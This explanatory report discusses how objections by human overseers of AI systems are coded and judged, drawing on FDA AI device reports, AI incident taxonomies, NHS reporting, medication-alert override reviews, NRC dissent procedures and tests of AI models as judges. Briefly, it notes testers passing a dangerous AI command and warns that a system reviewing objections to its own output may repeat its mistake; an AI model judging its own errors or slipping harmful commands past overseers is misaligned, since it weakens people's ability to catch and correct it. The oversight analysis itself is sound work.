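*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the last kind. A program for predicting diabetes might show its result as log odds, which most people other than statisticians find hard to convert into a probability. A log odds of 1.4 means a probability of about 80%. If a doctor takes 1.4 for a low score, "user error" is an accurate code, but other doctors will probably make the same mistake until somebody changes the display.

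The sequence of events is also easy to lose in feedback on chat assistants. Users can usually give an answer a thumbs down, and some assistants then offer a short list of complaints, such as "inaccurate" or "ignored instructions", that apply only to that answer. If the tenth answer ignores a condition from the user's first message, "ignored instructions" is true but doesn't show when the assistant stopped following the condition. Someone would have to read the whole conversation to find out, as Wink's developers did with coding sessions.

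Jabin's paper is an argument and contains no new data. Jabin accepts that adding fields to the form, such as the software version or a link to earlier incidents, helps, but thinks that finer lists change where the limits fall without removing them. Jabin thinks language models don't remove the limits either, because a program that sorts narratives still produces categories.

I think that is right, but it proves less than it seems to, because comments have some of the same limits. The caseworker's two sentences about Daniel Reyes can't show that 39 other offices have the same fault, but a count of matching errors by software version might. Jabin's paper still calls classification "indispensable" for surveillance, learning and governance, and recommends reading the counts alongside narratives and other evidence that preserves the context.

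### What the codes left out of reports on AI devices

American device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Babic and colleagues linked 823 devices that use AI to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Each report has an event type and a narrative, and in the cases below the narrative changes what the type appears to mean.

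| Event type | Reports | What some of the narratives describe |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 857 | A man used an expired cartridge of test strips in his glucose meter |
| Injury | 84 | An analyst's mistake led to a false negative in a heart test |
| Death | 2 | In one case the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing suggested a link |

Two people who used the same glucose meter died, and in both cases a spouse told the company about the death. Someone who read only the event types would conclude that AI devices may have killed them.

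The injury is harder to classify. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from Heart Flow, a heart analysis product, and later developed serious chest pain. A scan showed that the first result had been wrong, and doctors sent the patient for an urgent heart procedure. The company investigated and attributed the error to an analyst, not to the software. Babic and colleagues therefore consider "injury" an inaccurate code. That seems too strict to me. If the analyst's work was part of producing the result, the patient was still harmed by relying on the product. The explanation also came from the company, which had an interest in finding that its software worked. Narratives, like codes, can attribute an error to a person before the cause is clear.

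The number of reports was also a poor guide to danger. The glucose meter and a product that identifies microbes account for 594 of the 943 reports, possibly because their makers are unusually careful to file them. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone if they happened again.

A separate set of codes describes what went wrong with the device. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, it has 27 top-level categories, one of which covers software, including AI. At that level, a biased model and an ordinary programming bug would fall into the same category.

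Some failures can't be seen in any single report, no matter which codes are on the list. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. For one healthy patient, the prediction isn't clearly wrong, since an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses. Asking doctors for longer narratives wouldn't reveal it, because no doctor has anything unusual to describe.

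The FDA's system also has no way to report drift, because drift isn't an adverse event. Drift occurs when a model's performance changes because the patients or the disease have changed. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions of use. It would be hard to detect drift from the existing reports anyway, because none of the 943 gives the location of the event and about a third lack the date.

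Similarly, caseworkers at the benefits office can object to a payslip that belongs to someone else, but none of them is likely to notice that the system now underestimates everyone's rent in one district by 5%. To find this error, the office would have to check a random sample of recommendations against the true figures.

### Lists made for AI incidents

Researchers have also written taxonomies specifically for AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, hosts several of them because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same event differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main taxonomies and finds that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

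| Scheme | What it sorts incidents by |
|---|---|
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | The system's purpose, the technology it uses and the technical cause of the failure |
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Tangible or intangible harm, and whether it has happened or may yet happen |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the event, whether it was intended, and when it arose |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Seven areas of risk with 24 subdivisions |

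The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The Reyes case would not be an incident under this definition, because the caseworker kept the payment going. The AI Incident Database's definition could cover it, because it includes near harm. Overseers' objections often prevent harm, so a list based only on harm that occurred will leave out many of those objections.

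Causes are hard to establish from public reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes an early trial of GMF in which expert annotators labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They marked each label as "known" or "potential", and 51% were "potential". An office with its own logs should do better, since its coders can look up what the system did.

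The evidence on agreement between coders is thin. Three people who helped develop the taxonomy of AI security incidents in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) used it to label five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels that coders share divided by the number of different labels they use between them. The average was 0.71, which is what two coders would score if they shared five labels and each used one more (5/7). Unlike kappa, the index doesn't correct for chance agreement, and people who helped write a list probably agree on it more than strangers would. ChatGPT's agreement with them was about 0.55, though that was a 2024 model. The coders disagreed most about harm, as the hospital staff did.

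Databases also differ in which events they include. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises one public collection for listing smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI. No AI system's decision caused the smog, though it may be a real harm of the AI industry. The paper also criticises the databases for lacking details such as version numbers, so readers can't tell whether an incident involves a system still in use.

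It is harder to say how many incidents fit no category. Sidhu and colleagues warn that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of technologies written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They offer this as an illustration, not a count.

The closest thing to a count comes from a Finnish study of incidents involving electronic health records. Vuokko, Vakkuri and Palojoki (2022), in *Preliminary Exploration of Main Elements for Systematic Classification Development*, sorted 501 incidents, starting from a list from earlier research. Two groups fit the list poorly: 33 incidents in which the software disrupted the normal steps of care, such as transferring a patient, and 89 in the list's medication section. Those 122 incidents, about a quarter of the total, needed two new main categories. The study covered ordinary software, so a list for AI systems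 might become outdated faster.

### When to add a category

People can revise a list. Purchase, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of applying a patient safety taxonomy*, asked whether PISA, the taxonomy they maintain, needed revision after COVID-19 changed medical care within weeks. Researchers had built PISA from 13,600 reports about primary care and then refined it for nine years. The team used it to code accounts from British patients and French family doctors during the first wave of the pandemic, and showed the results to a group of experts.

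One French patient was vomiting blood. The doctor repeatedly advised calling the emergency services, but the patient's daughter was afraid that the patient would catch COVID-19 in hospital. The patient died seven hours after the first call. This was coded in PISA as a delayed diagnosis, with "behaviour – patient/family" as a contributing factor. Patient behaviour contributed to 24 of the 48 delayed diagnoses that the doctors reported. Fear of infection was a recurring theme, but the codes did not record it.

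The experts considered adding codes such as "patient fearful of attending healthcare service" but decided against it. They thought the existing code was enough to flag patient behaviour for a closer look, and someone could then read the narratives. One expert said that a group that kept adding codes could "just go on forever".

Several of those experts had helped to develop PISA, so they weren't neutral judges. Their decision is still sensible, but only because somebody kept the narratives. If the doctors had only chosen "patient behaviour" from a menu, researchers could not have distinguished frightened families from forgetful ones. The group does accept some new codes. For example, a study of British prisons added "lockdown rules" because staff there could not always let a patient out of a cell.

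A new category seems worth adding if it would lead to different action. An office needn't add one for every odd document that its AI system misreads. But errors involving namesakes warrant their own category, even if there are only three a year, because fixing them requires changing the matching software, and a better address feed won't help.

### What happened when England changed its system

Revising a list has drawbacks, which England's health service recently experienced on a large scale. Between 2021 and 2024, its hospitals stopped sending incident reports to the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) and began sending them to a new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* compares monthly averages for the periods when each system was dominant.

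| Physical harm | Old system, per month | New system, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

If these figures were comparable, recorded deaths would have more than doubled. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. Hospitals uploaded reports to the old system in batches, so they had time to check the harm level first, but the new system receives reports immediately. Staff were also unfamiliar with the new system, a different mix of organisations was using it, and some may have stopped giving priority to minor incidents.

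The five levels had hardly changed. The new system renamed "death" as "fatal" and clarified the boundaries around moderate harm, which may explain part of the rise in the moderate and severe levels. A new form or a new way of submitting it can also change what people enter, so an office may be unable to compare its records with those from earlier years even if it keeps the same menu options.

England had a chance to measure the break between its old and new reporting systems, because most organisations kept sending reports to the old one after joining the new one. If analysts could match the two reports of the same fall, they could see whether staff graded it differently. But the systems have no direct link, and NHS England doesn't yet know how many incidents appear in both. It also paused its official statistics during the change, publishing the last ones from the old system in October 2022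 and resuming publication in April 2025.

### Revising a list and keeping the comparison

A workable rule is to keep the original words, date each version of the list, and recode old entries when the list changes. Vuokko and colleagues also recommend recording the list's name and version, documenting how it developed, and planning its maintenance from the start. After a revision, the benefits office's record of the Reyes case might look like this.

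| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Caseworker's words | Her two-sentence comment about the other Daniel Reyes, unchanged |
| Version of the AI system | 4.1 |
| First code | "Data error", chosen by the caseworker from the list of January 2026 |
| Second code | "Document belongs to another person", assigned by a coder from the list of January 2027 |

The second code is stored beside the first. If it replaced the first, nobody could reproduce the totals in last year's report or find out why they had changed.

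The office can merge two categories by adding their old counts, but to split one it needs the original comments. Say it recorded 300 data errors in 2026, and in 2027, under the new list, coders find 24 namesakes. The manager wants to know whether the fault is getting worse, so a coder rereads the 300 comments from 2026, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. The coder finds 22 namesakes, which means the fault is about as common as before.

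Recoding a sample saves time but gives imprecise counts of rare faults. If the coder read 100 of the 300 comments and found 7 namesakes, the best estimate for the year would be 21, but the true number could easily be from about 10 to 40.

The same coder should read both years' comments in mixed order with the dates hidden, because someone who knows that namesakes are a concern this year may find more of them in this year's comments. If a language model does the coding, the office should run the same model with the same instructions on both years. The office should count entries without a comment separately, because they can't be recoded. To see how a new menu changes what caseworkers choose, the office could give a randomly chosen half of them the old menu for the first month, which would provide the overlap that England could not use.

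The version of the AI system matters as much as the version of the list. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years. Until then the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Those eight reports describe TruDi without machine learning, so counting reports by product name would combine two rather different devices.

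To decide when to revise its codes, the PISA group has coders write a note whenever no code describes something important in a narrative. The group then discusses whether to add a code or widen an existing definition. The office could hold such a discussion twice a year. A developer who needs to fix the matching fault shouldn't have to wait for it, since the caseworker has already described the problem in a comment.

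The office should also avoid changing the list in the same week as a major update to the AI system. Vuokko and colleagues put off subdividing their new medication category because the hospital was still introducing its software and some of the problems would probably disappear. If an AI system changes every month, there may never be a quiet period, but the office can still keep using the old list for a few weeks after the update so that a jump in the count can't be due to the new categories.

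## Deciding later whether the objector was right

Suppose the office has found 22 objections in which a caseworker said the software had matched a claimant to a namesake's document. Some of these objections may be mistaken. For example, a payslip might seem to belong to someone else only because the claimant mistyped his date of birth. Somebody should adjudicate each objection, or rule on whether it was right, before the developers rebuild the matching software.

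Hospitals have the most experience with judging objections later, because researchers there have often reviewed overridden medication alerts to decide whether each override was sound.

### How reviewers judged 300 overrides

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Over three years, prescribers at 36 primary care practices overrode 3,221 of 4,120 such alerts (78%). The researchers judged a sample of the overrides as follows:

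1. Six doctors, pharmacists and nurses drafted criteria for an appropriate override. They tried them on 50 overrides and revised them until they agreed on more than 90%.
2. The researchers drew 300 overrides at random from prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts. They took 200 from the 25 who overrode most often and 100 from the rest.
3. One researcher searched each patient's record for six months of kidney results, the doctor's notes and earlier drugs, looking for anything that supported the stated reason.
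4. A doctor then reviewed each case. The two reviewers' agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.93.
5. They settled their remaining disagreements by discussion with a third reviewer.

After dropping 11 cases, such as duplicates and cancelled prescriptions, they judged 85 of 289 overrides appropriate (29.4%).

The reviewers made these judgments too late to change the prescriptions, the last of which dated from 2011. Cho and colleagues recommended focusing on the few prescribers and drugs behind most of the overrides. But the most frequent overriders were right almost as often as the others (28% against 32%), so a hospital that retrained only them would have missed much of the problem. New prescriptions might be a better target. Of the overrides by doctors and nurse practitioners, reviewers approved 72 of 201 for renewed drugs but only 2 of 43 for new ones.

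The reviewers judged the prescription, not the reason the prescriber gave for it. Eight doctors' overrides carried the reason "new evidence supports therapy of this type", but the reviewers approved them because the patient's kidney results were near the threshold, or because the doctor had tried a substitute or started with a minimum dose. A benefits office would do better to judge the decision, the reason and the system separately, because the three judgments can differ.

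| Question for the reviewer | The payslip was a namesake's | The payslip was the claimant's, but he had since lost the job |
|---|---|---|
| Was it right to continue the payment? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the caseworker's reason correct? | Yes | No |
| What did the system get wrong? | It matched the wrong person | It treated an old payslip as current income |

If the office recorded only "objection upheld" in both cases, the developers might look for a matching fault that played no part in the second.

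### How much the verdicts vary

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. They give an overall range of 29.4% to 100% for the share of overrides judged appropriate. The 29.4% comes from the kidney study, but some results for single types of alert are lower. The ranges below come from the individual studies they list.

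| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Drug outside the hospital's approved list | 57% to 83% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
| Patient's age | 14% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |

The review's summary gives different limits of at least 63.4% for allergy alerts, up to 95% for interaction alerts and at least 27% for kidney function alerts. The 63.4% seems to be a mistake, because the review's table lists it as the share of allergy alerts that prescribers overrode in one study. The 0% for interaction alerts comes from a single intensive care study by Rehr and colleagues, so it is weak evidence about interaction alerts in general.

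The share of overrides that are appropriate clearly depends on the type of alert. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) found that, at a single institution, nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were not. Results also vary widely within one type. One study of kidney alerts in intensive care found 27% of overrides appropriate, and another found 87.5%. The gap may come from differences in the prescribers, the alerts or the reviewers' criteria, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

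The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on how serious the alerts are. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) evaluated more than 16,000 interaction alerts at one site. Reviewers judged 45.4% of all the overrides appropriate, but only 0.5% of those for high-priority interactions. The researchers counted 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides, so most overrides, including many that the reviewers considered wrong, led to no detected harm. A manager could therefore report that the same prescribers were wrong in more than half of their overrides, or that about 95% of those overrides led to no detected harm.

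### Why agreement is not enough

The reviews that reported agreement had kappas from 0.79 to 0.97, which is much better than the agreement on harm scores. High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, though.

But kappa only measures how much reviewers agree, and they can agree on a wrong ruling. In the kidney study, the group had revised the criteria until its members agreed, which removes ambiguity but can't reveal a shared mistake. Suppose the benefits office decides that an objection to a document is justified only if the name on the document differs from the claimant's. Two reviewers would both reject the objection in the Reyes case, because both men are called Daniel Reyes. They would agree perfectly on all 22 namesake objections while wrongly rejecting every one.

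Medical criteria can also go out of date. In the kidney study, doctors and nurse practitioners made 116 overrides involving the diabetes drug metformin, and the reviewers judged 80 of these inappropriate. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its warnings and accepted metformin for some patients with moderately reduced kidney function. Some of the 80 might be judged appropriate today, although neither the patients' cases nor the level of agreement between the reviewers has changed.

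An office can test its criteria by asking experienced caseworkers who did not write them to judge a sample of cases without using the criteria. If the caseworkers keep approving objections that the criteria reject, the criteria probably need revising. The office could also follow up some cases until the facts are certain, for example by asking the employer named on a payslip whom it employed.

### When the reviewer knows how it ended

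Reviewers judge a decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney showed this in 1991 by asking 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases where an anaesthetic had harmed the patient. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

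The anaesthetists relied on their own sense of reasonable practice. Written criteria might reduce the effect but probably wouldn't eliminate it, because phrases such as "adequate monitoring" leave room for judgment.

The same thing could happen at the benefits office. The caseworker continues Daniel Reyes's payment because the payslip isn't his, and six months later an income check shows that he had an undeclared job all along. A reviewer who knows this may rule that she was wrong to object, even though the system had used another man's payslip and she had no way to know about the job.

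The remedy is for the reviewer to give two verdicts. The reviewer first sees only what was available when the caseworker objected, and records a verdict. The software then reveals what happened later, and the reviewer can add a second verdict but can't change the first. The first verdict is the fair one for judging the caseworker, and the second helps the developers, who need to know about the undeclared job. Hospital reviewers often can't separate the two verdicts this neatly, because they have to read later records to find out whether a doctor who chose "will monitor" ordered the test.

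### When the file lacks what the objector saw

Most prescribers in the kidney study justified their overrides by saying the patient had tolerated the drug before. Cho and colleagues sometimes had difficulty finding evidence of this in the charts, for both the overrides they approved and those they rejected. Some kidney values were also missing, so the researchers used a different estimate. For 47 overrides, prescribers chose "other" without typing an explanation.

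It wasn't always clear who had objected. Physician assistants had entered 39 of the prescriptions, and the researchers could not tell whether the assistant or the supervising doctor had seen the alert, so they left these prescriptions out when they compared types of prescriber.

If reviewers treat missing evidence as evidence against the objector, people who write little will appear wrong more often than they are. Reviewers therefore need a third verdict, "can't tell". Suppose they review 100 objections, find 50 justified and 20 unjustified, and can't decide the other 30. The true share of justified objections is then between 50% and 80%. Counting the 30 as unjustified would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 71%.

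Fewer cases should stay undecided if the software saves a copy of the screen at the moment of the objection, the documents the overseer opened, and the version of the AI system. A copy of the screen can't capture a phone call from the claimant, so the reviewer should also be able to ask the caseworker. This should preferably happen within days, because after a year she may remember less about the case than the file contains.

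### Accepted recommendations that nobody reviews

In the kidney study, prescribers accepted 899 alerts, and the researchers reviewed none of them. Slight and colleagues likewise judged only overrides of interaction alerts, 496 in all, but prescribers had accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts in that study, or about 9,900. Some prescribers who accepted an alert may have cancelled a drug that the patient needed.

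This gap is more serious in AI oversight, which is largely meant to catch the system's mistakes. Most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through, and a review of rejected commands would have missed all of those failures. The Allegheny County researchers could measure missed errors only because they recalculated the scores for all cases, regardless of what the call workers had decided.

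An office can review a random sample of the recommendations its staff accepted. Suppose staff override 200 of 1,000 recommendations and accept the other 800. Reviewers find that the system was wrong in 150 of the 200 overridden cases. They also check a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations and find 5 errors, which suggests about 40 errors among all 800.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
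|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| System wrong | 150 | about 40 | about 190 |

The caseworkers caught about 79% of the errors (150 of 190). Without the sample, the office would know that 75% of its overrides were justified, but not what share of the errors caseworkers caught. The estimate is rough. With 5 errors in 100, the true number of errors among the 800 could easily be from 13 to 90, so the share caught could be from about 63% to 92%.

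Reviewers should also see disputed and undisputed cases in mixed order, and give their first verdict without knowing what the caseworker decided. Otherwise they may defer to a colleague they respect, or look for faults only in the files marked as disputed.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure for dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with one of its established positions. They submit a Differing Professional Opinion. (A separate "non-concurrence" process covers documents that are still in draft.) The directive by NRC (2023) describes the main steps:

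1. The objector explains the disputed position, the alternative and the consequences of ignoring it, and can suggest reviewers.
2. A program manager screens the objection and may first try to settle it informally.
3. A panel, normally of three, takes the case. It should include one person from the objector's list. Nobody on it should have authority over the objector and, as far as possible, nobody should have helped to form the disputed position.
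4. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the objector to agree to it. The objector's motives and qualifications should play no part in the review.
5. The panel sends its report to a senior manager, who is free to reject its conclusions.
6. The manager sends the objector a decision with reasons, and assigns any follow-up work.
7. An employee who disagrees can appeal to the agency's top official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

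The agreed summary is particularly useful. If the benefits office had recorded only "data error", a reviewer could have spent a week checking Daniel Reyes's address. Asking the caseworker to confirm a one-sentence summary of the issue would have prevented that.

The main weakness is in the sixth step, where the manager who decides normally heads the office that issued the disputed document. The panel is fairly independent, but its report isn't binding. An appeal partly makes up for this, but contractors can't file one.

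The procedure is also slow. The agency aims to issue a decision within 135 working days and to resolve any appeal within another 77. With the 15 days allowed for filing the appeal, the whole process would take about 45 weeks. That may be reasonable for a dispute over reactor safety, but it would be far too long for a dispute over one housing payment.

Staff used the procedure only 28 times between 2004 and 2014, according to NRC (2014). The agency surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, eight thought the panel had been knowledgeable and impartial, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small and excludes objectors who had left the agency, some perhaps because of the dispute. Among NRC employees in general, 18% worried that using the procedure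 could affect their careers, and another 46% were unsure.

In an NRC survey, however, only 32% of formal objectors said their views had been fully considered before the decision, and 63% felt excluded from work activities afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The survey probably concerned the process for draft documents. The agency's inspector general substantiated several claims that objectors had received poor performance reviews.

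For the NRC, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*. Objectors mostly worried about whether the processes worked, while the managers who made the decisions mostly worried about the staff time involved. Harrison proposed spending less time on minor or repeated issues and bringing in a mediator, without restricting who could object. The 2023 directive adopted parts of this proposal, including the attempt at a quick settlement. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports that former NRC officials at a 2025 workshop still wanted faster decisions and effort in proportion to the safety risk.

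A panel can make useful findings even when it rules against the objector. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a dispute over letting the Palo Verde plant run with an emergency generator out of service. The campaign group complains that managers picked most of the panel, and that a majority then sided with management. But the panel made 18 observations about how the NRC had handled the approval. One was that the NRC had no guidance for plants that split a request in two, as Palo Verde had by asking first for 21 days and then for 62.

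The records can also be useful to people outside the dispute. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior members of Congress asked the NRC for every differing opinion on its current rewrite of nuclear rules, along with management's responses. A count of objections by category would have been of little use to them.

### How radiologists stopped scoring each other

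Radiologists use a different method because they have far more cases and the disputes are smaller. Under RADPEER, a scheme run by the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who reads a new scan also looks at the previous one and scores the report a colleague wrote on it. The lowest score means agreement. Higher scores mean the colleague missed something, and the score rises with how easy it should have been to see.

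Scoring fits easily into the working day and produces numbers for each radiologist. But critics argued that colleagues scored the same miss differently, hesitated to give each other bad scores, and learned little from the scores. Many departments have since moved to peer learning, which doesn't use scores. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including difficult findings that someone caught. The original reader gets private feedback, and the group discusses the case without naming the reader.

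Peer learning, like other voluntary reporting, can't provide an error rate, so a department that wants one still needs a random sample.

A benefits office could use both models. Caseworkers could discuss ordinary objections every month, as radiologists do, and a small independent panel could hear the few that challenge a rule or the design of the AI system. If 20 caseworkers object that the system should never stop a payment based on one payslip, somebody with authority over the system has to answer them, because discussing individual cases won't settle the matter.

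### Whether an AI model could rule

Reviewing thousands of objections by hand is expensive, so offices will want to give the work to AI models. That seems reasonable for factual disputes with good records. A model can compare the date of birth on a payslip with the one on an identity document. The best models in the Minnesota incident test were right on about 98% of the complete cases.

It is much less clear whether models can settle disputes over judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers rated the model-written proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed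 by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these was 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs. Almost all the models scored within that range, so Fable 5's lead over the others is uncertain. But the results show no sign that more generally capable models are better at this kind of judgment.

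They also don't prove that the models were wrong. The test measures agreement with researchers, who may share a mistake, just as reviewers of medication alerts can. Research proposals are also unusually hard to judge because nobody yet knows which would succeed. The evidence is strongest against letting a model decide objections such as "this recommendation is unfair", where there is no document to check.

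A model's verdict can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model Llama 3.3 70B recognised only 5.4% of weak research proposals under a standard prompt. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the share of good proposals it recognised fell from 100% to 74.4%. An office could make most objections look justified or unjustified by rewording the prompt. It should test the wording on old cases with known answers and settle it before the review begins.

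Two different models can rule on each objection, with people deciding the cases on which the models disagree. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared two AI judges by asking people about disputed cases, because cases on which both judges agree can't show which is better. Human participants sided with one judge in 63% of the disputed pairs, though the difference was not statistically significant. People should also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, since both models may make the same mistake.

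A system should probably not rule on objections to its own output. In *rTaste* (2026), AI research agents were better at proposing useful experiments than at judging their own proposals. A model that has mistaken one Daniel Reyes for the other might also repeat the mistake when it reviews the objection.

### Sending the ruling back

A caseworker who never hears what happened to her objection can't learn from it, and she can't correct the reviewer either.

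*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where pharmacists reviewed prescribers' overrides of very severe interaction alerts. The pharmacists needed to send a recommendation in only 3.2% of the reviewed cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations. A review that reaches the objector in time can therefore change the patient's treatment, unlike a study published years later.

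Prescribers rejected the other 21% of the recommendations. Some may have been stubborn, but others may have known something the pharmacist didn't. A reviewer who never sends rulings back can't find out whether they did.

There is less direct evidence that feedback makes people object more often or more carefully. The family doctors whose recorded exceptions were nearly always sound received feedback on bad ones, but that study had no comparison group without feedback. The British anaesthetists reported much less under a scheme that gave them little or no feedback, though they also distrusted its managers. Harrison concluded from interviews at the NRC that a bad experience can deter both the objector and colleagues who hear about it from raising concerns later. How a reviewer explains a ruling may matter as much as whether the objector wins.

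A useful reply would tell the caseworker what the reviewer decided, why, and on what evidence, and what will change. In the Reyes case it might read: "You were right that the payslip belongs to someone else. The system matched it by name alone. The developers will add a check on date of birth by 1 March." If the reviewer disagrees, the reply should invite her to point out anything missing from the file. It should go to her before it goes to her manager, if the manager needs to see it at all.

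The ruling should also stay open to revision. The NRC won't reconsider an issue it has already decided unless there is significant new information. That limit is sensible, because without it one determined objector could occupy the reviewers for years. For the benefits office, new information might be a letter from the employer, a change in the law, or the same complaint from a second caseworker. A change in the criteria should count too. If the office drops its rule that a namesake's document must show a different name, it should find every objection it rejected under that rule, reconsider each one, and tell the caseworkers and any claimants who lost money.
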